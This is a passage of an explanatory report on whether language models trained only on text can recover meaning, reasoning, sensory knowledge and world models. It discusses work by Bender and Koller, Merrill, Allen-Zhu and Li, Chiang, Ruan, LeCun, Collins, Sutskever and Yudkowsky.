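The Java example is closer to this report's subjects. In it, a language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model never sees a compiler, a compiled program, or an example of what any program outputs for a given input. Someone then asks it to run a program and give the result. Bender and Koller admit that the test seems unfair and say this is their point, because knowing what Java means includes knowing how to execute it, and in their view the code alone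 doesn't contain that knowledge. They make the same argument about a system that learns from English text and unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a new picture are jumping.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, object that what people intend affects which words they choose, since otherwise nobody could communicate. In the inequality's terms, the mutual information between meaning and text is above zero, and a model can learn at least those effects. They also think the octopus has too little to read. Two castaways' messages contain little about bears, but the octopus could tap the transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for twenty years. They find it plausible that it would then have something reasonably creative to suggest about sticks.

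Bender and Koller expected this reply. They say that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases. For example, a child who has learned to carry digits can add numbers that no one has added before. The objection works only if the octopus cannot learn such rules from text, which is what the thought experiment was supposed to show.

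Sahlgren and Carlsson concede that a model trained only on text could not recognise a real bear or swing a real stick. They reply that understanding is a family of abilities, and that treating it as one thing that a system either has or lacks is the "singleton fallacy" of their title. Someone may understand "door" by using the word correctly in an essay, by pointing at a door, or by opening one for someone carrying boxes. The octopus lacks the last two abilities, which is a serious handicap when the subject is a coconut catapult but matters much less when it is prime numbers. To show that there is no largest prime, the octopus would need to know how "prime", "divides" and "number" relate to one another, but it would not have to recognise any object on the island.

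Bender and Koller also accept that a learner might get the meaning of Java from the unit tests in code on GitHub. These are short programs that check whether other code gives the expected result, so they pair inputs with outputs. But the learner's developers would have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, which would amount to partial grounding. It isn't clear that a text predictor needs this help. Suppose a program sets x to 3, adds 4 to it and then asserts that x equals some number. A model that calculates 7 will have a lower loss on that number than one that guesses, even if nobody has told it what a test is. Researchers can test whether models learn to make such calculations by experimenting on networks trained on programs.

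### What assertions reveal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the question about unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can use an "assertion oracle", which answers only whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and is always correct. No real collection of code provides this much. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that lets a second program, without access to the oracle, always tell whether two expressions are equal in a given context.

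They first prove that the learner can succeed when an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in simple arithmetic. The learner tries all strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until the oracle confirms that one equals the expression. The search stops at 8 for 2+6, 5+3 and every other expression equal to 8, so equal expressions get the same representation. The procedure is too slow to be practical, but it proves that assertions alone can be enough.

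Their second theorem is a negative result about a family of small Python-based languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether some number n is less than M. Suppose the learner has asked about many values of n up to 1,000, and the oracle has always confirmed that n is less than M. M could still be 1,001 or infinite. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and whenever it does, at least two languages still fit all the answers. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, without which the programs remain partly unintelligible.

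This is a true failure of identifiability, but it depends on requiring correct answers for every n, however large. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for values up to a million. A programmer who could run these programs but not look up M would have the same problem after any finite number of runs, so the difficulty isn't specific to text. Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions do not give enough signal to recover meaning fully. They expect natural language to be harder still, but say they have proved nothing about natural languages.

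### What entailment reveals

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Proofs consist largely of such steps, so a learner that could recover entailment from text would have something it needs for mathematics. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that this is possible under certain assumptions about how people write.

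Their simplest case has speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. Imagine that people have zero, one or two cats, with equal probability, and that only three sentences exist: "I have no cat", "I have at least one cat" and "I have at least two cats". A person with two cats can truthfully use either of the last two sentences and picks each half the time. The sequence "at least two, at least one" therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12, and so does "at least two, at least two". The equality holds, and having at least two cats does entail having at least one. In the other direction, "at least one, at least two" has probability 1/12 but "at least one, at least one" has probability 5/12, because people with a single cat say it too. The equality fails,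 as it should. A reader who had never seen a cat, and had only the frequencies, could find this out.

Real people don't talk like that. A more realistic version follows the philosopher Paul Grice and assumes that speakers try to be informative and brief. The condition becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of a text. Intuitively, y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself. A later correction weakened this result, because some rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other also satisfy the equation.

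The theorem describes an ideal model that knows every probability exactly. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text someone would need to get the probabilities by counting. They would need about 10¹⁰ sentences to cover four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many, to cover ten-word sentences. A network that generalises could need far less, but they doubted that the networks of 2022 estimated the probabilities of rare sentences well enough. They also proved a more general result with a weaker assumption. Text determines any relation between meanings as long as, for each pair of rival meanings, some text is more probable under one than under the other. This is identifiability again. The proof shows that a method of recovering the relation exists but does not supply one, and there may be no practical or even computable method.

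Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The models' probabilities separated entailed from non-entailed sentences well above chance on several standard collections, but mostly in the direction opposite to the theory's prediction. The theory predicted that writers would avoid entailed sentences as redundant, but the models found them more likely than others. Pairs that depended on "and" and "or" did follow the original theory. Models that predicted text better also did better on the reversed test, and in one model whose training the team tracked, scores on three collections rose sharply at about a billion tokens.

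Merrill and colleagues suspected that people are more redundant than the theory assumes, so they looked in books, news, reviews and other text for entailed sentences, which follow from what came before. They found roughly two to nineteen per thousand, whereas speakers who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one in ten thousand. About 44% of their examples were repetitions, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, the conclusion "so it is very likely to be an edaphosaur" (an extinct reptile-like animal) follows from the argument before it. Mathematical writing is full of such conclusions, which probably makes entailment easier to learn there than a theory of efficient conversation would suggest.

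These results are evidence against the claim that text contains no signal about meaning. They also show that a proof of possibility is weak evidence about real text, since the theory's main prediction had the wrong sign. The researchers could see the reversal only because people had already labelled which pairs were entailments. A network does not need those labels to use the pattern for predicting text, but the experiment measured only a partial sensitivity to entailment, which is less than the ability to follow a proof.

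### When the fact is in the text but the model cannot use it

A model may fail to learn a fact in a usable form even when the text states it in full. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models on the biographies alone, then on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?". They tested the models on questions about the other half.

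The next paper in the series, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), found that models given one biography per person could memorise the text but could hardly answer questions about it. Their average accuracy was 9.7%, and neither a larger model nor longer training solved the problem. Accuracy rose above 96.6% when each person had five biographies that gave the same facts in different wordings, with the sentences in shuffled order.

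Allen-Zhu and Li looked inside the networks for an explanation and found that, after varied training, a network stored a person's details almost entirely at the tokens of the person's name, so a question containing the name could retrieve them. After training on one wording, the details were spread over the other words of the biography, and the name alone could not retrieve them. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one, which suggests that the networks had learned a general way of storing such facts.

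Repeating facts in different words therefore helps even when there are no errors to average out. The rest of the training text also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers into the training text from the start, the model needed only one biography per person to reach 86.6% accuracy on questions about people whose questions had been left out of training. With more realistic biographies written by a language model, accuracy was 77.7%.

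The experiments date from 2023 and used models with a few hundred million parameters at most. Other researchers later confirmed the results with a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and Allen-Zhu and Li found much the same with 20 million invented people. A formula from one specialist paper may appear in print in only one wording, while the law of gravitation appears in thousands. This may partly explain why the models Huang and colleagues tested could not recall many of the published formulas.

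### The blurry JPEG

People sometimes confuse the complaint that text is lossy with the complaint that a model keeps only part of the text it was trained on. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares ChatGPT to a compressed image file that keeps the general appearance of a picture and discards detail. His example is a photocopier that saved space by storing one copy of regions that looked alike. It printed a sharp copy of a house's floor plan with all three rooms labelled 14.13 square metres, although two of them had other areas. Chiang thinks that chatbots make false statements in much the same way, when a model fills in text that it has not kept.

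He describes what is lost when a model learns from text, whereas the critics' second premise concerns what is lost when people put thoughts into text. The loss he describes is real, since a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, occupies 20 gigabytes, while a trillion tokens of English take up about 4,000 gigabytes. A larger model can keep more of the text, and a model with a search engine can look up the original, but neither remedy recovers a thought that nobody wrote down.

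Losing the exact words may even be an advantage. Chiang observes that the best way to compress a million worked sums would be to derive the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator, which could then do sums that were never in the file. He argues that GPT-3, a model from 2020, had not derived those rules. It was nearly always right with two-digit numbers but only about 10% of the time with five-digit ones, and it seemed not to carry the 1, although the web contains plenty of explanations of carrying. These errors were good evidence that GPT-3 had learned a poor approximation of arithmetic, but not that text had lost the rules, since they were in its training text.

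Chiang also proposed a test of his analogy. A JPEG gets worse each time it is resaved, so the analogy would fail if models began to produce text good enough to train other models. He suspected this would take a major breakthrough. Later that year, Allen-Zhu and Li recommended having a small language model rewrite rare but important documents before training. The rewriting model does not need to know the facts already. By the data processing inequality, its paraphrases cannot contain more information about the world than the document and the rewriting model together, but they can make the facts much easier for the next model to use.

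## What writers leave out: reasoning, sensory experience and practical skill

A mathematics textbook might contain the sentence "Since n is odd, n² − 1 is divisible by 8" without explaining why. Any odd number has the form 2k + 1, so n² − 1 equals 4k(k + 1), and because either k or k + 1 is even, the result is a multiple of 8. A reader who knows some algebra can work out these steps and check them. But a reader can't deduce what burnt sugar smells like, and a beginner who has read a book about cycling will still fall off. Text leaves something out in all of these cases, but the missing reasoning is much easier to recover than the smell or the skill.

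### Unwritten reasoning

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, largely accept the critics' description of text. They regard a web page or research paper as the compressed result of a longer process of thought, and suspect this is one reason language models need so much more text than people do. People who read a paper work out why each claim follows. Ruan and colleagues therefore have a model write out the missing reasoning and background, which they call latent thoughts, and train on these along with the original text.

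Let X be a piece of text and Z the thought behind it. Z is a hidden variable, because nobody recorded it. Ordinary pretraining models only the probability of X, but here the model learns the two together:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z),

where p(Z) is the probability of the thought and p(X | Z) is the probability of the text given the thought. In the textbook example, "divisible by 8" is hard to predict from "n is odd" but much easier after the line n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). The method also needs a way to guess the thought from the text, written q(Z | X).

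In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, guessed the missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim. A program cut each document into pieces of about eight sentences and gave GPT-4o-mini each piece along with the three before it. One web page, for example, included an instruction to centre data before a statistical analysis, and GPT-4o-mini added an explanation of how uncentred data would distort the result.

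The training is ordinary next-token prediction. For each piece of text, the program places the thought before or after it at random, with equal probability. The model learns to reason before writing when the thought comes first, and to guess the reasoning behind the text when the thought comes after.

Ruan and colleagues tested this on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and no special training in mathematics. They continued its pretraining on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, repeated or rewritten to reach a total of 8 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on 8 billion tokens of such pages without repeats. They tested each model on MATH, the collection of competition problems, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

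| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding latent thoughts helped more than supplying nearly seventeen times as much raw text. But GPT-4o-mini had learned mathematics from far more than 480 million tokens, and OpenAI had also post-trained it, so the data processing inequality allows its additions to contain information that was missing from the web pages. The scores are good evidence that a small model learns more from explicit reasoning than from the usual abbreviated kind, but weaker evidence that anyone could recover the reasoning from those pages alone. Ruan and colleagues also tried separating the thoughts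 from the passages they explained and mixing them with unrelated text. The MATH score fell only to 22.4%, so much of the benefit on that test came from reading worked reasoning of any kind, but the GSM8K score dropped to 20.2%.

Ruan and colleagues then tried to do without the stronger teacher. They first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini, to get it started. After that it wrote its own thoughts, in a loop:

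1. For each piece of a separate collection of 1.92 billion tokens, the current model writes four candidate thoughts.
2. The program gives each candidate a weight, w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X), and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
3. A fresh copy of TinyLlama trains on the collection with the chosen thoughts and becomes the model for the next round.

The weight is higher for thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the text more probable. Suppose the model assigns two candidates equal plausibility and was equally likely to write either, but the text is ten times as probable after the first. The program will then pick the first candidate ten times as often as the second. Dividing by q stops the program from picking an obvious remark merely because the model writes it often.

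Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off, although models that also trained on practice problems kept improving in the fourth. The models from the loop did better than models trained on the same web pages without thoughts, even with the same amount of training. Generating more candidates also helped. On GSM8K, however, models that had not trained on the practice problems scored lower from round to round, perhaps because training on so much mathematical text had weakened their ordinary English.

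This is better evidence that reasoning can be recovered, because the gains after the first step came from the model's own work on the web pages. But GPT-4o-mini supplied the initial examples, and the experiments used one small model and mostly mathematical text. The procedure doesn't check whether a thought is correct or whether the writer ever had it. Whether the writer had it hardly matters for learning mathematics, since a valid derivation is just as useful if the writer found the result another way.

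Other methods need no teacher at all. In *Quiet-STaR* (2024), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters generate a short thought after every token of ordinary web text, and reinforced the thoughts that made the following words easier to predict. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.9% to 10.9%, although it had not practised on such problems. Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia later proposed a similar reward for use during pretraining:

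reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p(next token | text so far).

A thought gets a positive reward only if it makes the actual next token more probable. Unlike reinforcement learning on checked answers, this method needs only existing text. It works only where reasoning helps with prediction, which is more often the case in a derivation than in a list of names.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, extended the idea from mathematics to general web pages. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens and had a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, write additional text. In one version, the larger model paraphrased each document up to 32 times. In another, they joined each document and all its paraphrases into one long "megadoc". In a third, they split each document at up to 32 points, and the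 larger model wrote a passage of reasoning at each point to connect the text before it to the text after it.

All three lowered the loss on ordinary web pages that the model had not seen. The team estimated that a model trained only on real text would need 1.48 times as much of it to match the loss from separate paraphrases, 1.64 times as much for joined paraphrases and 1.80 times as much for added reasoning. By that estimate, 200 million tokens with added reasoning gave the same loss as about 360 million tokens of real text alone. Joining the paraphrases worked slightly better with the original document last, where the model had to predict the detailed version from looser ones. The team suspects the same effect that Finzi and colleagues found with chess, where the model learned more from predicting in the harder direction.

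The small model's gains may again come partly from its teacher, Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times as many as the small model received. The team believes the gains do not come simply from the larger model, but it is more worried about this with added reasoning than with paraphrases.

Some reasoning may still be impossible to recover from text. A published proof rarely mentions the approaches that failed, and many different sets of failed attempts could have led to the same proof. This omission matters little for following the proof but could matter more for discovery, where knowing which ideas to abandon is a large part of the work. Letters, laboratory notebooks and online discussions do preserve some of these failures.

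### Sensory experience

People born blind learn about colour mostly from what others say, so their knowledge of it is a test of how much language conveys. The idea that they could never really understand colour dates back to the philosopher John Locke, according to the National Eye Institute (2021). In 1978 the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked people who had been blind from early life, people who had lost their sight later and sighted people which colours resembled which. The American Scholar reports that the three groups gave very similar answers, although the early-blind group varied more and tended to swap a few similar colours, such as gold and yellow. The early-blind participants said they had learned about colour from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

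In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested whether blind people can reason about colour, since knowing that red is closer to orange than to green might just be a matter of memorising facts. Participants judged, for example, how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Blind and sighted people agreed that two bananas or two stop signs probably match, and that two cars may well not. They also gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's colour has a purpose. However, blind people were less likely to give "yellow" as the colour of a banana or "red" as the colour of a stop sign. They had apparently learned general principles about colour from language better than they had learned the colours of particular objects.

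That order makes sense, because a model can learn an arbitrary fact only if someone happens to mention it, while thousands of remarks about different objects are evidence for the general principle. This is also encouraging for learning science from text, since a scientific law is more like the general principle than like the colour of a banana.

Blind people's knowledge of appearance has gaps, though. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked both groups about the size, shape, texture and colour of animals. The two groups agreed less about colour than about shape and texture, even though colour is easier to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people rely mainly on inference, for example that a crow has feathers because it is a bird. But a computer program that learns only which words tend to occur near one another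 can partly reproduce both groups' answers, so language may also supply some of this knowledge directly. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that, in the same results, both groups knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. People presumably mention the size of elephants far more often than they compare bears with cows.

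Unlike a text predictor, blind people have bodies, hear sounds and touch objects. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked four language models the same questions about roughly 4,442 words that psychologists had earlier asked more than 4,000 people. The questions covered 18 dimensions. Seven, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, did not involve a particular sense or movement. Six were about how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, such as smell, and five were about how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands.

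For each model and dimension, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model's ratings agreed with an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings agreed with each other. The table counts the dimensions where they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of dimension | GPT-3.5 (text only) | PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
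| Not tied to a sense or movement (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The text-only models failed on every dimension of sense and movement, though their ratings on many of these dimensions correlated to some extent with human ratings. Movement was the hardest area overall. Xu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people seldom describe their movements in words.

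Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the dimensions that human raters associate with vision, and the strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in the improvement. In the comparison between Gemini and PaLM, it explained only 26%, and Gemini matched people on none of the sensory dimensions despite its training on images. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI has not published, so images may account for only part of its improvement.

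All four models are now old, but newer ones still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 models, two psychology experiments in which people listed the properties of abstract concepts. The people's lists included many feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. No model's answers had a correlation above 0.37 with the human ones, whereas the ceiling set by people's answers was above 0.9. The models came closer when asked for ratings instead of lists. The researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models that corresponded to senses, inner states and social concepts, so a model may represent these aspects of a concept without mentioning them.

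*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* notes that training a model further on some of the human sensory ratings can substantially improve its own ratings. Either the model had already learned something from text that its answers did not reveal, or it learned this from the extra ratings.

Some failures of this type have causes other than missing senses. Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, gave models fifty examples of phrases sorted into two groups and asked them to sort new ones. For example, the phrases in one group might contain a capital letter in an odd place or end with a punctuation mark. Five of the six text-only models in the main comparison averaged between 45% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%, and the sixth averaged 60%. Lee and Lim attribute this to a lack of sensory experience, but capital letters and full stops are part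 of the text. For several of the tasks, a more likely cause is the division of text into tokens, which hides the spelling of words from the model. GPT-4o did much better, and Lee and Lim could not explain why.

Lee and Lim compare a language model to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Jackson argued that she would learn something new when she first saw red. If he is right, text cannot convey all knowledge. But Mary could already calculate the wavelength of red light and explain how the eye responds to it, so what she lacks is not part of the physics that the four tests cover.

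### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun has an argument about the quantity of sensory data that doesn't depend on Mary. By the age of four, he estimates, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and at roughly one byte per second per fibre they carry 2 megabytes per second. The child has therefore received

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

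A large language model might train on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text, but it is only about as much data as LeCun estimates a young child receives through the optic nerve. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. In an earlier version of the estimate, he assumed ten times as much data per nerve fibre and a smaller text collection, so the child received about 50 times as much data as the model.

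The arithmetic is reasonable, but it counts bytes, which do not measure useful information. By the same estimate, an hour spent looking at a blank wall delivers about 7 gigabytes, roughly three times the text a person would read in seventy years at an hour a day. LeCun replies that redundancy is an advantage, because a learner can discover structure only where one part of the data predicts another. Pure noise would indeed teach nothing, but a blank wall is extremely predictable and also teaches almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues measured learnable structure directly and found more of it in web text than in the same number of tokens of small images. They did not test video, which is what LeCun has in mind.

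Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, so he missed nearly all of the visual data in LeCun's estimate. He became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711 and lectured on optics. His career makes it hard to believe that mathematics depends on the volume of data passing through the eyes, but it doesn't prove that text would have been enough, because touch and hearing must have taught him a great deal about the physical world.

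LeCun's comparison is more convincing for the abilities he usually discusses, such as clearing a table or learning to drive in a few weeks. Video shows details of how a cup tips or a cloth folds that nobody would bother to write down. A model that had only read about cups might be poor at predicting exactly when one will fall.

### Practical skill

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described tacit knowledge in 1966 with the remark that we can know more than we can tell. Cycling was one of his favourite examples. A cyclist who starts to lean to one side steers into the lean, and the curve keeps the bicycle from falling. At speed v and angle of lean θ, the curve needs a radius of about

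r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, this comes to about 29 metres. Polanyi observed that cyclists obey such a rule without knowing it, and that knowing it doesn't enable anyone to ride.

A text predictor could learn this formula, derive it from Newton's laws and use it to answer questions. It would then pass the application test on the physics of bicycles without being able to ride one. The example shows that physics and cycling are different kinds of knowledge. To support the claim about science, a critic needs a case where scientists depend on something they cannot write down.

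In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. None of them built a working laser from published articles alone, and every success involved contact with people who had already built one. Some builders had copied the length of an electrical lead without realising that it mattered.

This is an example of scientific knowledge that was missing from the written record, and it supports the critics' second premise better than surfing does. But human readers lacked it too, and a physicist with only the articles failed just as a text predictor would have. The knowledge could also have been written down, since anyone who understands why the lead must be short can explain it in a sentence. Collins later distinguished knowledge that people happen not to have written down from knowledge that depends on the human body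 or on living in a community. Text can eventually supply the first kind.

Collins also claims that someone can learn to discuss a specialist job as specialists do by spending enough time in conversation with them, without ever doing the work. He calls this ability interactional expertise, and the ability to do the job contributory expertise. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, and in a test published in 2006 he tried to pass for one of them. A physicist in the field wrote seven questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine researchers then compared the two sets of answers. Seven could not tell which came from the physicist, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

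In related experiments, colour-blind people, who had spent their lives among people who talk about colour, could pass as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch could not pass as people who have it, presumably because they had heard much less talk about it. Like the results with blind people, these findings suggest that how much someone learns about an experience they have never had depends on how much others say about it.

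The gravitational-wave result is limited evidence about what can be learned from text. The questions did not require calculations, which Collins could not have done, so the test provides little evidence about applying knowledge and none about making discoveries. It also used only nine judges. And Collins had learned by talking to physicists face to face, where he could ask questions and be corrected, whereas a pretrained model has learned only from text.

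In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs Sociology of Knowledge*, Collins credits language models with startling improvements in handling language, but argues that learning from the internet is not the same as growing up in a society. People get their first sense of what is true and whom to trust from those around them, while a language model gets a substitute for this later, when its developers correct it. He thinks this difference is why chatbots state made-up claims as fluently as facts. He allows that future systems with better speech and vision could go through something more like an upbringing.

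His worry applies most at the edge of research, where specialists often know from conversation which published results nobody in the field believes. It applies less to mathematics and programming. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and programmers do much of their work in writing, leaving behind bug reports, reviews and records of every change. Experimental physicists leave much less of a written record of manual skills, such as tightening a bolt by feel.

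### Is thought separate from language?

Critics also argue from neuroscience that if people think with something other than language, a system that learns only language might become fluent without learning to think. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts and an understanding of other people.

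Mahowald and colleagues draw their evidence partly from brain scans. A network of areas, usually in the left half of the brain, responds when people read or listen to sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or work out what a computer program does. The researchers also cite people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, usually after a stroke. Some can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about causes. The researchers judged that language models had nearly mastered formal competence in English, but that their functional competence remained patchy and often needed special training or outside tools.

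That judgement, from April 2024, describes the models of the time. The brain evidence is more durable, but it concerns where in the brain people do arithmetic, while the critics' argument depends on how a learner can acquire that skill. Most people learn their multiplication tables by hearing or reading them, whatever part of the brain they use afterwards. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a model can learn much scientific and everyday knowledge from language, because people convey it that way, but they regard how far this can go as an open question.

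Lupyan and colleagues argue that the ready-made distinctions in a vocabulary help people think as well as communicate. They cite evidence that people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even when they live in a society that uses numbers. Deaf children without access to a sign language have difficulty with some spatial reasoning and with understanding what other people think. In experiments, interfering with people's use of language makes it harder for them to learn rules.

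They also interpret the brain scans differently. A skill can move into specialised areas as a person gains practice, so finding it separate from language in adults doesn't show that language played no part in developing it. They cite people with aphasia who do badly on nonverbal reasoning tests, or have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. The other researchers cite different results from people with aphasia. The two sets of results are compatible if language helps with some kinds of reasoning and a person can manage others without it, but they rule out the simplest version of either view.

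A text predictor's ability to learn reasoning depends on whether the distinctions stored in language are enough to rebuild the reasoning that produced them. Lupyan and colleagues note that models often do better on difficult tasks when they write out intermediate steps before answering, without pictures or other nonlinguistic material. This suggests that a machine can reason in language even if people reason in something else. Lupyan and colleagues also predict that networks trained only on nonlinguistic data should struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds, however much data they receive. If this prediction failed, it would count against their view.

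## Does predicting text require a model of what produced it?

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that predicting text well requires understanding it. His example, in a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), was predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective novel, when the detective is about to reveal it. A model that knows only which words tend to follow which can do little better than pick a suspect at random, but one that has kept track of the clues should do much better, because the novelist planted them to lead to that name.

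Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network that predicts it accurately learns some representation of the process that produced it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Yudkowsky (2023) gives the best-known version in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, where he credits Sutskever with observing that learning to predict text is learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

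Such a network would have to learn what researchers call a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the process that generated the data. For the novel, the state includes who was in the library at nine o'clock, and the rules include how guilty people behave. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with how a brain predicts sensory input. Someone who meets a tiger can best predict the next few seconds by knowing that tigers pounce and bite. If Sutskever is right, the critics' third premise, that prediction rewards surface patterns, holds only for models that still predict badly.

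However, a world model may reduce a text predictor's total loss very little. If eight suspects are equally likely, the loss on the murderer's name is 3 bits, so solving the crime reduces the loss by at most 3 bits over a novel of perhaps 130,000 tokens. A model could get part of that reduction without following the clues, by learning to give the least suspicious character a probability of 1/2. Its loss on the name would then be only 1 bit whenever that character was guilty.

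Text also shows the world as people see it. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that pretraining data is like "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Predicting a chemistry book of 1770 requires knowledge of phlogiston, the substance that chemists of the time thought burning things gave off, but not of oxygen. Sutskever also said that current models generalise dramatically worse than people, so even he doesn't think that prediction has already given them a full understanding of what produced their training text.

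### Text that is harder to predict than to write

It is tempting to suppose that a model trained on human writing can at best become as capable as the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky argues against this with examples of text that takes more ability to predict than to write. One is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as

8,633, 89, 97.

The writer chose two primes and multiplied them. A predictor sees the product first, so it has to find the factors, which in this case could mean trying 24 primes. For a product several hundred digits long, no known method would find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

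His second example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of scrambled characters called a hash. Computing the hash is quick, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. Anyone can write a line that gives the hash first and the text second, but nobody can reliably predict the text. If the text came first, a predictor that had learned the function could get every character of the hash right.

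The results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary case. A chemist who reports the melting point of a new compound can copy it from an instrument, while a predictor would have to work it out from the molecule's structure. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. To predict which wrong answer a particular pupil will give, it helps to know the right answer as well as the pupil's habits. An actor can convincingly play a pupil who is bad at arithmetic without being bad at it themselves.

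In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that predicting human text is harder than being a human. When readers objected, he explained in the discussion that he meant only to refute the inference that a model trained to imitate human text can't acquire abilities that humans lack. His main critic agreed that this inference is wrong.

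Another reader of the post, who writes as titotal, expected a model trained only on human chess games to model human players and lose badly to Stockfish, a leading chess program. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, which is beginner level. It played at about 1,500 when it always chose its most probable move. Different players make different blunders, so the most probable move avoids many of them. A network trained on games between players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The first result shows that a predictor can outperform the people it learns from, but 1,500 is still some 2,000 points below Stockfish.

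### What the argument leaves open

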